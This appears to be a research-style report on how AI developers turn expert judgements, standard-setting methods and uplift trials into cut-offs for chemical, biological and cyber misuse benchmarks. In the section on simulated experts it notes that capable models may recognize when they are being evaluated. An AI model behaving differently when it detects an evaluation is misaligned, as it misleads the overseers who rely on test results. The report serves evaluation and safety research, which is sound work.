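An expert could score well just by giving ranges wide enough to contain almost anything, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. If these two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 60 times the weight of the second. Analysts usually also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a set minimum. This is harsh when there are few questions, because about one well-calibrated expert in ten will score below 0.1 by chance.

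A bigger difficulty for AI misuse is finding suitable questions. Someone who knows how many cases of a disease a country reported last year may have no idea how much a chatbot would help a novice in a laboratory. The Cybench workshop and the methodology developed from it gave every expert equal weight.

### From a cyber benchmark to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran the workshop for the research organization SaferAI to try to connect scores on Cybench to one step of a cyberattack. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

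In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into the systems of a large American company and now has to develop and deploy malicious software there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The workshop's experts saw this figure, then estimated the chance of success if the group had an AI model that could solve a particular puzzle but no harder one.

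The researchers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They dropped two of the seven for misreading the question. The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organization split between them. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read and estimate alone, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts whose figures are available for every puzzle, and the last column gives the means calculated from those estimates.

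| Human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of late 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

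That second range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks consist of many messy, connected problems, so a model's success on a self-contained puzzle is weak evidence that it could help with one. Its members added that few criminals know how to use a model well.

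Suppose a developer decides that danger begins when the chance of success doubles, from 25% to 50%. On Group A's estimates, a model reaches that level between the third and fourth puzzles. On the average of all five experts, it does so between the fourth and fifth. On Group B's estimates, even a model that solves the hardest of the five puzzles falls well short. The experts considered the same benchmark and the same criminals, yet their estimates would put the cut-off in quite different places, or not within these five puzzles at all. Measuring models more precisely on Cybench wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagreed about what a given score means. Murray and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

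Agreement within a group is also less reassuring than it looks. On the fourth puzzle, Group A's estimates moved from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60% after five minutes of discussion. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. A developer that convened only Group B would have seen two experts both give 38% and might have concluded that the answer was fairly certain.

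The workshop had other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. Their probabilities would depend on the answers, so some of the spread in estimates may come from how the question was worded.

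### Combining the answers

Even when all the experts understand the question, the rule for combining their answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. For example, if three experts estimate a group's chance of success at 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three estimates become 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is about 0.061, which converts back to a probability of 0.061/1.061, or about 5.8%. This is about half the result from the mean. If the developer thinks danger begins at 10%, the mean puts the model above that threshold, while the other two rules put it well below.

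The mean is the right choice if one of the three experts is correct and nobody can tell which. Each figure then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall probability is 12%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three figures are imperfect estimates based on the same evidence, and each is about as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor.

The rules also differ in how much one extreme answer changes the result. A very high answer can greatly raise the mean, and a very low one can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the third expert had said 60% instead of 30%, the mean would rise to 22% and the geometric mean to 8.5%, while the median would stay at 5%. If the first had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.3%.

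A median resists both, but when a panel splits into camps, it depends on which camp has more members. For the hardest Cybench puzzle, the five experts' median estimate is 70% because three of them happened to be in Group A. With two experts from Group A and three like those in Group B, it would have been 38%.

For rare dangers, the mean will usually be the most conservative of the three. That is a legitimate reason to choose it, provided the developer does so before seeing the answers. But a developer that uses the mean to give the most worried expert more weight has already allowed for disagreement, and shouldn't widen its safety margin for the same reason.

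### Longer studies and simulated experts

The SaferAI team's December 2025 methodology deals with several of the workshop's problems. A model now counts as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in more than 90% of attempts. Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, work in their own time, and stay with the same risk model throughout. They get simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) question their reasoning during discussion.

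The method keeps each expert's answers together when it combines them. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. If an expert thinks that AI helps a lot at every step, the risks calculated from that expert's answers reflect all of those judgments together. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so this is a form of averaging, and the most worried experts still strongly influence the expected harm.

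All this takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, and few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine.

SaferAI tried using language models as simulated experts. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to generate profiles of imaginary specialists, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. They then had a language model answer as each of five of these specialists. Each time, the model analysed what a benchmark task requires, gave a range, checked itself for overconfidence and underconfidence, and settled on an estimate. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

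These estimates rose as the benchmark tasks got harder and changed sensibly when the researchers altered the attacker's skill or the company's defences. They also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but that is weaker support than it sounds, because a simulated panel cannot match both groups when they disagree as much as the two in the Cybench workshop did.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a stricter test, in which the true answers were known. They hid one AI system's score on a cyber benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score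 in only 39% to 80% of cases. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting what a criminal would do with the model.

Using AI models to produce these estimates is also circular. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question, and that more capable models may recognize when they are part of an evaluation. The circularity would be most serious if a developer used its own model to help set the threshold for the next one.

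Simulated panels seem more useful for improving the questions. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a ransomware study with a simulated panel, its answers differed from the human panel's. They traced the difference to an ambiguous question, reworded it and got consistent answers. It would take little effort to do this before taking up a month of the real experts' time.

### What happened when experts could be checked

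In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

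The participants also estimated when AI would reach this capability, which they thought would multiply the risk by five. The median answer in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio tested current models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey, so the median forecast was at least five years too late.

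It doesn't follow that the annual risk was 1.5% from April 2025. Experts who expected the ability to arrive after 2030 may have imagined it in a system that could also do many other things, and their 1.5% may be an estimate of the risk from that system. To prevent this, the survey asked them to suppose the test took place in early 2026, but it is hard to know how well that worked. The early result may also mean the test was easier for AI than the experts had assumed, which would make passing it a weaker sign of danger.

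A second study went back to its forecasters after the result was known. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with AI models too. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

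| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect. But 27% would have been about 20 people, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

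The superforecasters came closest on both numbers, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the virologists came closest on the uplift ratio. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 0.8 in the trial, though dividing one median by another is a rough method.

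The two studies offer no simple correction for expert opinion. The first panel expected AI to take far longer than it did to excel at a virology test, and the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Both mistakes would make sense if specialists thought the written test was closer to laboratory work than it is. If so, a cut-off on such a test may cause more false alarms than a developer's experts expect.

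When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI increased success from 5% to 25%, their median rose to 0.7%, so they did treat the trial as relevant. But this fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled their estimate of the risk. Much of the estimate depends on things the trial did not measure, such as whether anyone tries to cause an outbreak. It also includes laboratory accidents, which are not misuse.

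Parry and colleagues also did something similar to Cooke's weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers the trial had revealed and looked separately at the best 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, roughly half the full panel's figure. The researchers admit that the choice of the top fifth was arbitrary, and people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting terrorism. But the calibration questions were at least about the right subject, and future trials could supply more of them.

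### Small panels and selected panels

A final panel of five or nine people is easy to criticize as too small. Murray and colleagues quote Akins, Tolson and Cole, who noted in 2005 that Delphi studies rarely have fewer than ten participants, but that there is no agreed panel size. Murray and colleagues reply that experts with the right knowledge are scarce, which is true but does not make the results more precise.

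Adding more experts from the same field has limited benefit because they have read the same papers, so their estimates are correlated. If each estimate has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.5, going from five experts to 50 reduces the standard error by only about 8%. Adding a few people who think differently is usually more useful. Having both a Group A and a Group B made the Cybench workshop more informative than a second Group A would have.

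This makes the selection of experts the more serious worry. People who work on AI and biological weapons have usually chosen the subject because they think it matters, and those who think the danger is exaggerated may not want to spend a month estimating it. A developer could also invite mainly sceptics, and would have a commercial reason to do so. Different kinds of expert can give different answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of the probability that a non-engineered pathogen causes a pandemic that kills more than 1% of people. The domain experts' figures were two to three times the superforecasters' at all three time horizons.

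The evidence so far doesn't show that the experts who worry most about misuse are always the ones who are wrong. In the Active Site study, virologists overestimated the success rates more than biosecurity experts did, although one would expect biosecurity experts to worry more. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, and others from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI.

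Organizers can't eliminate selection bias, but they can help readers see its effect. They can state how many people they invited and how many refused, recruit on both sides of the main disagreement, and publish each group's estimates separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports its author's estimate alongside those of six subject experts and five superforecasters, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on who was asked.

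### Judging events that have never happened

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check forecasts of an AI-enabled catastrophe against past records, as engineers can with models of flood risk, and that waiting for a catastrophe in order to check the forecasts would defeat their purpose. Even a long period without one would be weak evidence of how large the risk is. If the annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of no such catastrophe in 50 years would be 86%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 47%.

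The usual reply is that experts can estimate the separate steps to a catastrophe instead of judging the whole at once. Researchers can test some of these steps, and the results give some idea of how much to trust the estimates for the rest. SaferAI checked one of its expert reviewers by sending him 12 probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one reviewer, and the probabilities concerned risk without AI, for which there is more historical evidence.

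The reply is only partly convincing, because experts were badly wrong about the steps in biology that have been tested. Their forecasts for the untested steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack, could be better or worse, and there is no obvious way to find out. It seems reasonable to treat a figure like 0.3% as at most a guide to the order of magnitude. Before the Active Site results came out, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

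Some decisions can be made despite that much uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may produce very different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI able to help half of non-experts make an influenza virus would raise the annual risk to 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against tricking models into giving forbidden help and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Someone could doubt both numbers and still accept that the safeguards are worth having.

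A cut-off is more demanding because the developer has to pick a particular score. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting thresholds may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. That is sensible, but if a panel's estimates differ by a factor of 200, an upper bound could justify almost any cut-off. A developer that relies on experts should therefore publish the cut-off implied by each group's estimates, as one can do for the two Cybench groups, and explain its choice.

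## How do expert judgements become a pass mark?

Licensing bodies have long had to turn experts' opinions about what is good enough into a number. Kane (2002), writing as research director of the American National Conference of Bar Examiners, distinguishes the "performance standard", which describes the competence a new lawyer needs, from the "passing score", which is the test score that represents it. In a misuse evaluation, these correspond to the capability threshold and the cut-off. A high score on a misuse test brings restrictions, whereas a high score on a bar examination removes them, but bar examiners also have to avoid excessive caution. In a companion article, Kane (2002) quotes the American testing standards, under which pass marks should be high enough to protect the public but "not so high as to be unreasonably limiting".

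Kane considers a vague performance standard a worse problem than an imprecise passing score. People who know what competence means can tolerate some error in the score, but without that knowledge they have no basis for choosing even an approximate one. The examiners' methods can therefore help a developer only once its capability threshold is clear, so they could not have settled the dispute over the wording of CB-2.

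### The Angoff method

Most multiple-choice licensing examinations use a method named after William Angoff. He described it in *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (Angoff, 1984), first published as a book chapter in 1971, but credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker.

The judges first agree on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the judge's pass mark. In Kane's example, the estimates for a four-question test are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. They add up to 2, so a candidate needs two correct answers.

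In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie say that judges who dislike probabilities can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. When estimates differ by more than about 10 points, Zieky and Perie have a judge with a high estimate and a judge with a low one explain their reasons. All the judges may then revise their estimates, but as in the IDEA protocol, they don't have to agree.

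On a misuse test, the equivalent of the borderline candidate is a model that only just has the dangerous capability. For a threshold about helping amateurs, the judges would imagine the weakest model that could significantly raise an amateur's chance of success, and estimate how often it would answer each question correctly.

This takes knowledge of what amateurs lack and of how models behave, and few people have both. In that case, Zieky and Perie advise choosing judges who have one kind of knowledge and giving them the other. Biologists could, for example, read transcripts from several models before they begin. Zieky and Perie also want a "reality check" against real test takers, because it is hard to guess how an imaginary person would answer. Guessing is harder in misuse tests because, unlike an experienced teacher who has taught many borderline students, no judge has seen a model known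 to be on the borderline of danger.

### A margin that others can dispute

Suppose four judges assess a benchmark of 100 questions and arrive at marks of 48, 55, 61 and 64. The mean is 57 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. Dividing the standard deviation by √4 gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the developer sets the cut-off at 50, it leaves a margin of about two standard errors below the panel's mean.

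The cut-off needs some margin below 57, because a cut-off of exactly 57 would miss about half of all borderline models. Luck with the questions adds a standard error of about 5 points on a test of this length. It is independent of the judges' disagreement, which has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the two combine as √(3.5² + 5²), or about 6.1 points. With the cut-off at 50, the chance of missing a borderline model falls to roughly one in eight.

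A critic who thinks 50 is too high can object that one in eight is too many and that the margin leaves no room for poor elicitation or for progress before the next test. They can also object that four judges are too few, since Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15.

A critic who thinks 50 is too low can also ask for more judges. With 12 judges and the same spread of marks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and two standard errors below the mean would be 53. A developer that kept the cut-off at 50 would then have to explain why it was three points lower.

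The standard error reflects only how much the judges disagree, so it leaves out any mistake they all share, such as overrating how closely a written test resembles laboratory work.

The judges also need to keep their own caution out of their estimates. In Zieky and Perie's scheme, the panel sets a provisional mark, and policymakers then adjust it, partly according to which kind of error they think is worse, which Zieky and Perie call a matter of values. If a judge believes the right mark is 61 but says 55 to be safe, and the developer then subtracts a safety margin, the same worry lowers the mark twice, and nobody reading the results could tell. A developer should therefore publish the panel's mark of 57 as well as its own mark of 50.

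### The contrasting-groups method

*Passing Scores* (Livingston and Zieky, 1982) helped make the contrasting-groups method standard. This method uses real performances instead of imaginary ones. Judges who know the candidates' work sort the candidates into "qualified" and "unqualified" without seeing their test scores. The organizers then set the pass mark at the lowest score at which most candidates were qualified.

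Kane prefers methods of this kind for licensing, because professionals have plenty of practice at judging other people's actual work. Zieky and Perie say the judges shouldn't see the scores, because they might treat the first few candidates as the standard and grade everyone else by how their scores compare.

To apply this to a misuse test, a developer would take models whose benchmark scores it already knows and have each one help with harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. Specialists would then mark each output as materially helpful to an amateur or not, without seeing the models' names or scores. They would need to agree beforehand on what "materially" means, for instance by comparison with what an amateur could find through a search engine.

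The table gives invented results for 60 outputs.

| Benchmark score of the model | Outputs judged | Materially helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 10 | 0 |
| 30–39 | 10 | 1 |
| 40–49 | 10 | 3 |
| 50–59 | 10 | 6 |
| 60–69 | 10 | 9 |
| 70–79 | 10 | 10 |

From a score of 50 upwards, most outputs are helpful. A cut-off of 50 also gives the fewest errors, with four helpful outputs below it and five unhelpful ones above it. Lowering it to 40 would leave only one helpful output below it but 12 unhelpful ones above it.

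Counting errors this way treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. Suppose instead that a miss is as bad as w false alarms. If a share p of the outputs in a band are helpful, leaving the band unflagged is as bad as pw false alarms per output, and flagging it produces 1 − p false alarms per output, so the developer should flag it when p is greater than 1/(1 + w). On these figures, a cut-off of 40 is best if a miss is between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 30 is best if it is more than about 9 times as bad. A developer that chose 40 could be asked whether it thinks a miss is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

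A cut-off of 20 would be too conservative at any value of w, because none of the outputs in the lowest band were helpful. But ten outputs are too few to be sure. If a quarter of such outputs were helpful, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten. The developer could check fairly cheaply whether its cut-off is too conservative by having specialists read more outputs from low-scoring models.

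Kane suggests that 50 to 100 candidates would probably be enough for a study of this kind, with 10 to 20 judges and several pieces of work from each candidate. Finding that many models would be difficult. Sixty outputs from six models are mainly evidence about those six, since outputs from one model tend to share its strengths and weaknesses.

The pass mark also depends on which outputs the judges see. Kane warns that judges are likely to set a low pass mark if they see only poor performances and a high one if they see only the best. A developer that showed specialists only its newest models would probably end up with a cut-off that was not conservative enough.

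Kane also describes a version that suits a small number of models better. Judges rate each performance from 2 to 8, where 5 means it just meets the standard. The organizers average the ratings, fit a line relating them to test scores, and take the score that corresponds to a rating of 5 as the pass mark. This method uses every performance, including those far from the border.

Developers' published reasons for the cut-offs described earlier include expert averages, a threat analysis and outside advice, but neither kind of exercise.

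### Evidence that the mark is right

In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that all such standards are arbitrary. Kane quotes his remark that it is "wishful thinking to base a grand scheme on a fundamental unsolved problem". Others replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious.

Kane accepts part of the criticism. He thinks nobody can say how much mathematics a school leaver must know, because students' plans differ so much and no specific harm follows from falling short. But a rule that buildings must withstand the earthquakes typical of their area has an obvious basis, even if engineers disagree about how much extra strength to require. A misuse cut-off has a purpose as specific as the earthquake rule's. Engineers can measure the stress a building will bear, but nobody has measured the benchmark score at which a model becomes dangerous.

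According to Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, the interpretation of a pass mark depends on assuming that the mark corresponds to the performance standard and that the standard suits the decision. Kane classifies the evidence for a pass mark as procedural, internal or external.

Procedural evidence concerns how the organizers ran the exercise. Zieky and Perie advise them to keep records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and defend every step later. For a misuse test, the records would include the description of the borderline model and each judge's marks before and after discussion. They should also list the judges' ties to the developer, since Zieky and Perie warn against judges with a personal reason to be strict or lenient. Good procedure makes it unlikely that a developer chose the pass mark to suit itself, but a careful panel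 can still set the wrong one.

Internal evidence concerns whether the results are consistent with each other. The organizers can check whether the judges agree and whether the questions the judges thought were hard turned out to be hard. They can also divide the judges into three or four groups that work separately, as Kane suggests, and see whether the groups arrive at similar pass marks.

Another internal check is to use a different method on the same test, as *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* (Livingston and Zieky, 1983) did at eight schools. Even methods that look alike can give different marks. In Leo Nedelsky's older method, judges cross out the wrong answers a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. On a question with four options, the chance of success can then be only 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%. A judge who would say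 75% under Angoff's method has to choose between 50% and 100%. *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980) concluded that the two methods' differences may matter more than their apparent similarities.

External evidence, which comes from outside the exercise, would show whether models above the cut-off help people more than models below it. An uplift trial is the obvious way to get it. Kane's account of hiring rules shows how much such evidence can matter. American courts threw out many height and weight requirements for police officers and firefighters because employers had not shown that they affected performance. Researchers later measured the work of fighting fires and estimated the minimum aerobic capacity it demands, a requirement that Kane does not consider arbitrary. Employers may still want recruits to exceed that minimum comfortably as a safety margin,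 because aerobic capacity declines with age.

Without external evidence, a developer can claim only that qualified people followed a sensible procedure and largely agreed. That is still more support than it would have for two round numbers with no stated reason, such as Anthropic's 50% and 80% for its long virology tasks.

### Why an expert average is not a danger level

An expert baseline is a norm, meaning a fact about how a group (here, specialists) performs. It doesn't establish the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

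A medical example shows the difference. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. Kane notes that the change was based on evidence linking higher weight to illness. If the Institutes had based the limit on the average American's weight instead, it would have risen as people got heavier, regardless of the effect on their health.

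The VCT's expert average of 22.1%, which Anthropic used as a cut-off, is one of the best-known expert baselines in biology. In the recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and test takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Some of the experts' errors may reflect real disagreement, since Ho and Berg observe that the questions approach the limits of what experts agree on.

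The marking rule also understates the experts' accuracy on individual statements. If a question has six statements and a test taker judges each correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.77⁶, or about 21%. At 90% per statement, it is about 53%.

These are close to the scores in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's Beam model with 12 others whose weights anyone can download. The report uses the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the VCT, on which experts scored 21.1%. Beam scored 52%, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. Beam's score was about two and a half times the experts', but on the six-statement assumption, Beam would have judged 90% of individual statements correctly and the experts 77%, a much smaller gap. Neither comparison shows how much a model would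 help an amateur.

Danger could begin at a score above or below the expert average. As Zieky and Perie stress, the average test taker is rarely the borderline one. Many virologists presumably score below the 22% average, and an amateur might still find them extremely useful, which suggests a lower cut-off. But a virologist in the room can watch an amateur work and correct mistakes the amateur would never think to mention. A model with the same score may be much less useful, which suggests a higher cut-off.

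If the expert average marked the start of danger, many existing models would already be dangerous. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored at least 48%, against an expert reference of 31%. Reflection AI still rated Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning it makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. This rating also depends on a norm, but it compares Beam with other models instead of people. That is a reasonable way to decide whether one more release would increase the risk. But if all the comparable models became dangerous together, each could still be rated "Limited".

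Norms are useful for setting cut-offs. Zieky and Perie argue that judgements of what people should be able to do always depend partly on what people can do. For example, nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes. They favour showing judges real scores after a first round of estimates. If an Angoff panel set a mark of 5% on the VCT, the organizers would see that it was below the expert average and ask whether the judges really thought such poor advice was dangerous.

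### Models with uneven abilities

These methods are hard to borrow mainly because a model's abilities can be uneven in ways that no human candidate's are. Human candidates vary too, and Kane calls it a formidable task to define one standard for people who are good at different parts of a job. But law graduates have had broadly similar training, so someone who writes good answers about contracts can probably also handle a simple contract. Examiners can't assume this about models, which in 2024 matched PhD students on biology questions but fell far short of PhD level at laboratory troubleshooting.

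Results can vary even between closely related written tests. In Reflection AI's comparison, Kimi K3 beat Beam by about 11 points in molecular biology, but Beam was slightly ahead in virology and ranked first among all 13 models on human pathogens.

Suppose half of the invented benchmark tests recall and half tests troubleshooting, and the Angoff panel expected a borderline model to get 60% of the first half and 54% of the second, or 57% overall. A model that gets 95% on recall and 19% on troubleshooting also scores 57%, as does one that gets 30% and 84%. If amateurs mainly lack troubleshooting skill, the second model could be dangerous and the first nearly harmless, but both fall on the same side of the cut-off.

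The developer could set a separate cut-off for each half and flag a model only if it passes both. Zieky and Perie call this conjunctive scoring and recommend it where one skill can't replace another, as when a student reads English well but can't speak it. Anthropic used this method when it required a model to reach human level on all four LAB-Bench tasks. But each half has only 50 questions, so the standard error from luck rises from about 5 points to 7, and the less reliable half can decide the result. Separate cut-offs could also miss a model that is excellent at troubleshooting but poor at recall, even though an attacker could look up the facts elsewhere.

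The contrasting-groups method handles unevenness somewhat better, because a specialist who reads a model's complete answer to a realistic task sees both the weak and strong parts. But the score that separates the groups may change when developers train models differently. If a new training method raises benchmark scores without making the outputs more useful, the old cut-off will cause more false alarms, and the developer would have to repeat the sorting with the new models to discover this.

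## What have uplift trials found?

An uplift trial can measure how much a model helps someone, provided the task is safe to set, whereas expert panels can only estimate it. Researchers have asked people to write plans for an attack, solve biology problems on a computer, and carry out procedures in a laboratory. Plans are the cheapest of these endpoints (the outcomes researchers measure), and laboratory work is the closest to what an attacker would have to do.

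### The first planning studies

RAND and OpenAI published controlled planning studies in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the p-value was 0.64 for the difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in almost two-thirds of such studies.

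OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who didn't, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

Both results are now too old to justify a cut-off. RAND's teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to know how much the model helps without them.

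### Anthropic's trials with novices and experts

In Anthropic's novice trial, described earlier, Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed raised the average mark to about 63%. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the plans written with Claude also had substantially fewer critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail. Critical failures matter because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail at a single step.

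The ratios from these small groups are a little more convincing together than separately, because they rise in the same order as Anthropic's ranking of the models' general capabilities: 1.53× for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so this is modest support.

The novice trial is relevant to CB-1. For the more advanced danger that CB-2 covers, Anthropic has run trials with experts and reported ratios of 1.82× and 1.97×. The higher ratio was for Claude Opus 4.5, on a written virology exercise for people with PhDs. The experts had a different task and less room to improve, so these figures don't represent a fall from 2.53×.

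In a 2026 trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the marks with a model and 37% with only the internet. The ratio was 1.7×, and a perfect score with the model would have made it 2.7×. The gain was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

### 527 teams and four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger planning study on an unnamed model before its release. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one person, since they also report 527 participants.

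Each participant worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Participants in the first three had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they could not act on the model's guidance, and experts because they might not need it. The nuclear scenario, where the task was to obtain and smuggle material, had no minimum level of education.

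The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups of 35 to 49 people. A crossover group spent six hours writing a plan with an ordinary search engine, then four hours on another day revising it with the model. A control group wrote a plan with the search engine and had no second session. A treatment group had the model from the start.

This allowed two comparisons. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and all the plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans between the two days.

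At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime graded each plan. They did not know whether the plan's writer had used the model, and facilitators had removed remarks that would have revealed it. If two graders disagreed widely, for example by 30 points or more on an estimated probability, the organizers brought in another grader.

Gupta and colleagues set what they call threshold exceedance criteria. The main one is material uplift, which depends on measures such as a plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success at each stage. At least one measure must improve in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction that requires stronger evidence when more measures are compared. It must also be at least 10% of the measure's range, or 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100%.

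The remaining criteria don't involve a comparison with the search engine:

- Expert-level instruction: graders rate at least 10% of the sampled conversations as equal to the teaching of an experienced educator with a PhD.
- Technical instruction: in more than 70% of the model-assisted plans, the model gave at least one piece of interactive technical instruction, which the researchers detected by keywords.
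- Reliability: the graders' average estimates of a plan's chance of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties are at least as high as the rates for real plots in the past. The technical and the operational experts each produce an average, and the lower one counts.

The developer declares uplift overall only if the model exceeds all the criteria. The table gives the results, with the historical rates in brackets.

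| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Technical instruction | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of delivery | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
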